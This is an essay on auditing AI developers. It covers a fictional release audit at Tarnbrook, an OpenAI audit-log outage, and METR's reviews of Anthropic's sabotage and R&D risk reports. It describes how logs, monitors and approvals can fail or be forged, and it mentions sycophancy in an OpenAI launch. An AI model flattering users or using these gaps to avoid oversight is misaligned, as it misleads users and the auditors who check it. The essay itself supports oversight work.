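Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three kinds. Model audits examine dangerous capabilities and safeguards such as refusals. They cost the most, go out of date fastest and can hold up a release. System audits cover things like logging, access controls and incident response. Governance audits cover release gates, escalation and overrides. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest because these arrangements seldom change.

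Most of the failures in the cases above were in systems or governance, so the cheaper audits would be a good place to start, as long as the auditor reads the exceptions managers granted as well as the written procedures.

Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders on its own. They are right, since the company pays the auditors and the public may never see their report. Gomez and colleagues add that it is hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company still led by its founder. Internal auditors are there all year, however, so they are more likely to know about a system that nobody mentions to visitors. But they may also stop noticing habits that would shock an outsider.

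The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed requires companies to assign responsibility for assessing their risk controls and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but it lets them choose who does the assessment.

Both kinds of auditor can miss problems that appear only in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) concludes that no single group can see everything, because users and outside researchers often encounter behavior that controlled tests don't produce. For example, outside researchers revealed what OpenAI's agents had done on the German wiki.

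### A release audit at Tarnbrook

Six months after its bad weekend, Tarnbrook, the fictional company with the pharmacy assistant, releases version 12 and hires an outside auditor. She has access to its servers, documents and staff, and does six checks.

| Check | Records to compare | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The test log and the weights on the live servers | Tests on a version other than the one released |
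| System prompt | The approved text and the complete text that reaches the model | Unreviewed edits or retired instructions |
| Dates | Timestamps of tests, approval and rollout | Approval before the results, or a skipped stage |
| Failed tests and objections | The test server's list of runs, testers' forms and the decision log | Omitted results or ignored warnings |
| Rollback | The settings saved for the old version and the log of a rehearsal | A slow or incomplete return to the old version |
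| Past fixes | The list of earlier repairs and a new test of each | A repair that no longer works |

She begins by comparing the hash, or fingerprint, of the tested weights with the hash of the weights on the live servers, and finds that they differ. The engineers explain that after testing, they converted the weights to less precise numbers to make the model run faster. This common step involves no retraining, but nobody had run the dosage questions on the converted version. When the team runs them, the converted model gets 195 of 200 right, compared with 196 before. Customers were probably fine, but Tarnbrook had still broken its rule about testing the version it ships.

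To check the system prompt, the auditor captures the text just before it enters the model, because other code might have added to the approved version, as happened with Grok. She takes samples from every app and language and ignores parts that should vary, such as the date. The Spanish-language prompts contain an extra sentence recommending the chain's own brand of painkillers. The marketing department added it through a separate tool, and no one reviewed it.

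The timestamps show that the head of product approved the release at 9:15 on Tuesday, before the dosage results arrived at 10:40. An engineer had said by phone that the results looked good, but the approval was still based on a guess. The rollout began on Wednesday, so a bad result could still have stopped it. The auditor uses times recorded automatically by the servers because people can backdate a form.

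The auditor looks for failed tests in the test server's list first, because the release team could have left something out of its summary. Of 64 tests, five failed at least once, and the decision log has explanations for four of them. The fifth, on children's doses, failed twice and passed on the third attempt, but the release team included only the pass in its summary. If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing this test each time, it has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³).

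She also finds a form on which a pharmacist wrote that the assistant was "too quick to reassure people". The minutes of the release meeting don't mention the objection. The head of product was free to disagree with the pharmacist, but should have answered the objection and recorded a reason. An auditor who traced objections this way at OpenAI might have found out whether anyone had named sycophancy before the April 2025 launch.

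Next, without warning, the auditor asks the team to return a test copy of the service to version 11. The team restores the old weights in 12 minutes, but the rollback doesn't cover the marketing tool, so the painkiller sentence stays. She discovers this only by comparing every setting with the ones saved for version 11. Tarnbrook had made the same mistake in a different tool six months earlier.

Finally, she tests two repairs from that weekend. She tries to take a rollout straight from 5 to 100 percent on the test copy, and the tool blocks it. She then sends a made-up complaint through the pharmacists' form, which is supposed to reach the model team. Nobody opens it for four days, because the engineer who used to read the complaints has changed jobs.

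Real safeguards can also stop working unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, states that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Regularly testing the classifier with an input it should catch might have shortened the gap.

The auditor checked whether Tarnbrook ran its dosage test properly, but it would take a pharmacist to judge whether the test includes the right questions. Her findings therefore do not prove that version 12 is dangerous, and a clean audit would not have proved it safe.

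### When the records disappear

Most of these checks depend on complete records. An incident at OpenAI shows how a company can lose them by accident.

In November 2025, OpenAI divided a large service into several smaller ones. Engineers did not correctly set an environment variable, a setting stored outside a program's code, on one of the new services, so it stopped sending some entries to the API audit logs. Customers use these logs to see, for example, who in their organization created a key or changed a user's access. An unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that should have detected the loss, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries.

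OpenAI opened an incident on February 19, 2026, after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix 2 hours and 17 minutes later. The gap had lasted between 81 and 110 days, depending on when in November it began.

The fault affected 18 types of event, and OpenAI could only partly reconstruct the entries. It permanently lost the details of who had made each change, such as the user and IP address. For six types, it could recover only the latest change to each item. If someone had raised a usage limit and later lowered it, the rebuilt log would show only the second change, and not who made it.

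These logs concerned customers' accounts, not OpenAI's model releases, and nothing suggests that anyone deliberately hid entries. But a similar fault could affect release records. An auditor who received such a log in January might have concluded from it that few changes had taken place.

The auditor should therefore check that a log is complete before relying on it. At Tarnbrook, she could ask an engineer to make a harmless change at a known time and then look for the entry. She could also compare the number of entries of each type with earlier months, or with a separate record such as the prompt's version history. The tamper-evident logs required at AAL-4 would not be enough, because they reveal changes to existing entries but not events the software never recorded.

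OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. It was also adding a second record, in its main database, of who made each change, which would have preserved the names.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best published evidence of how inside access works in practice. They assess Anthropic's arguments about risk but don't test whether the company followed its release gates, so they are only partly comparable to the Tarnbrook audit.

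Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's questions that year also revealed the miscommunication at Anthropic over grading Claude Opus 4's reasoning. For its March 2026 review, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that readers of a published summary have little chance of finding.

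The most important disagreement concerned Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

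Anthropic's public sentence accurately stated the company's best estimate but left out its doubts, as the shortened charts for NASA's top reviewers had done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, yet found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. There is good reason to publish such doubts, because an early warning is most useful while the company is still unsure.

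METR published this review on November 5 together with a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training methods, computing power and the scores of internal models, read Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, and interviewed about 15 employees. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The length of the study and the range of evidence resemble AAL-2, although METR investigated one question, not the whole company.

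METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Because the estimates vary so much, the dispute over August is about how Anthropic should have described ambiguous evidence, and an honest company could have chosen either wording.

Readers can't judge the evidence for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands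 for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.)

METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, since readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

The terms varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter October review of part of the August report, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part, but did neither.

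On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Company computers help protect secrets, but they could also let Anthropic see what the evaluators are looking at. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work in environments where the company can't observe or influence their tests.

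### Limits and possible remedies

A team that expects an audit can forge a missing approval before it begins. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors are much better at finding mistakes than fraud. Unannounced sampling makes forgery harder. The auditor chooses a few past releases at random, collects the records the same day, and compares the forms people filled in with automatically generated logs. A forged approval would then have to match the test server's records and the deployment log. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

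Random selection also makes it harder for a company to steer the auditor toward its best work. The number of releases or records she needs to examine depends on how rare the failure is, as with the samples of graded reasoning.

Payment creates another problem, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. It still needs Anthropic's permission to return. METR's willingness to publish its disagreements is reassuring, but one company's tolerance of criticism is little evidence of how others would react. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the findings, and call for alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026. Companies could, for instance, pay into a shared fund and let another body assign the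 auditors.

Confidential evidence makes it hard to tell a careful auditor from a friendly one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge their work. Cotra also thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. This is a strong objection to auditing broad safety claims, but a weaker one to the Tarnbrook checks, because checking whether two hashes match doesn't require scientific judgment.

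Anthropic's heavy redactions six weeks after Cotra's essay show how far companies may be from this ideal. But such redactions are not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Where secrecy is necessary, the auditor can give the full report to the board and sometimes a regulator, and publish a summary. A second auditor could check the first one's conclusions against the same evidence.

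Companies also release models faster than people can audit them. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, so a four-month audit would finish after the next model was out. Tarnbrook could automate the comparisons of weights, prompts and dates and run them on every release, including small updates. The auditor would then have time to study a few releases closely and review governance twice a year.

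Some decisions leave no record. A tester may keep quiet about a doubt because managers dismissed the last one, or a manager may read an objection and forget it. Auditors can learn about these decisions only by talking to people, and fear can keep people from talking, especially at a company like OpenAI, which three former employees say punished them for speaking out.

Protected interviews with employees would help an auditor find process failures. The auditor should choose whom to interview from the full staff list, meet them without managers or company lawyers, and keep their names out of the report. She should also interview enough people that the company can't easily guess who told her what. Employees can misremember or hold grudges, so she should look for a document or a second witness before accepting a serious accusation.

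Interviews can miss a gradual slip in standards even when people answer honestly. NASA's engineers could truthfully have told an auditor that they had followed the procedures and judged the O-ring damage acceptable. A more useful question would have been what damage they now accepted that they would have rejected two years earlier.
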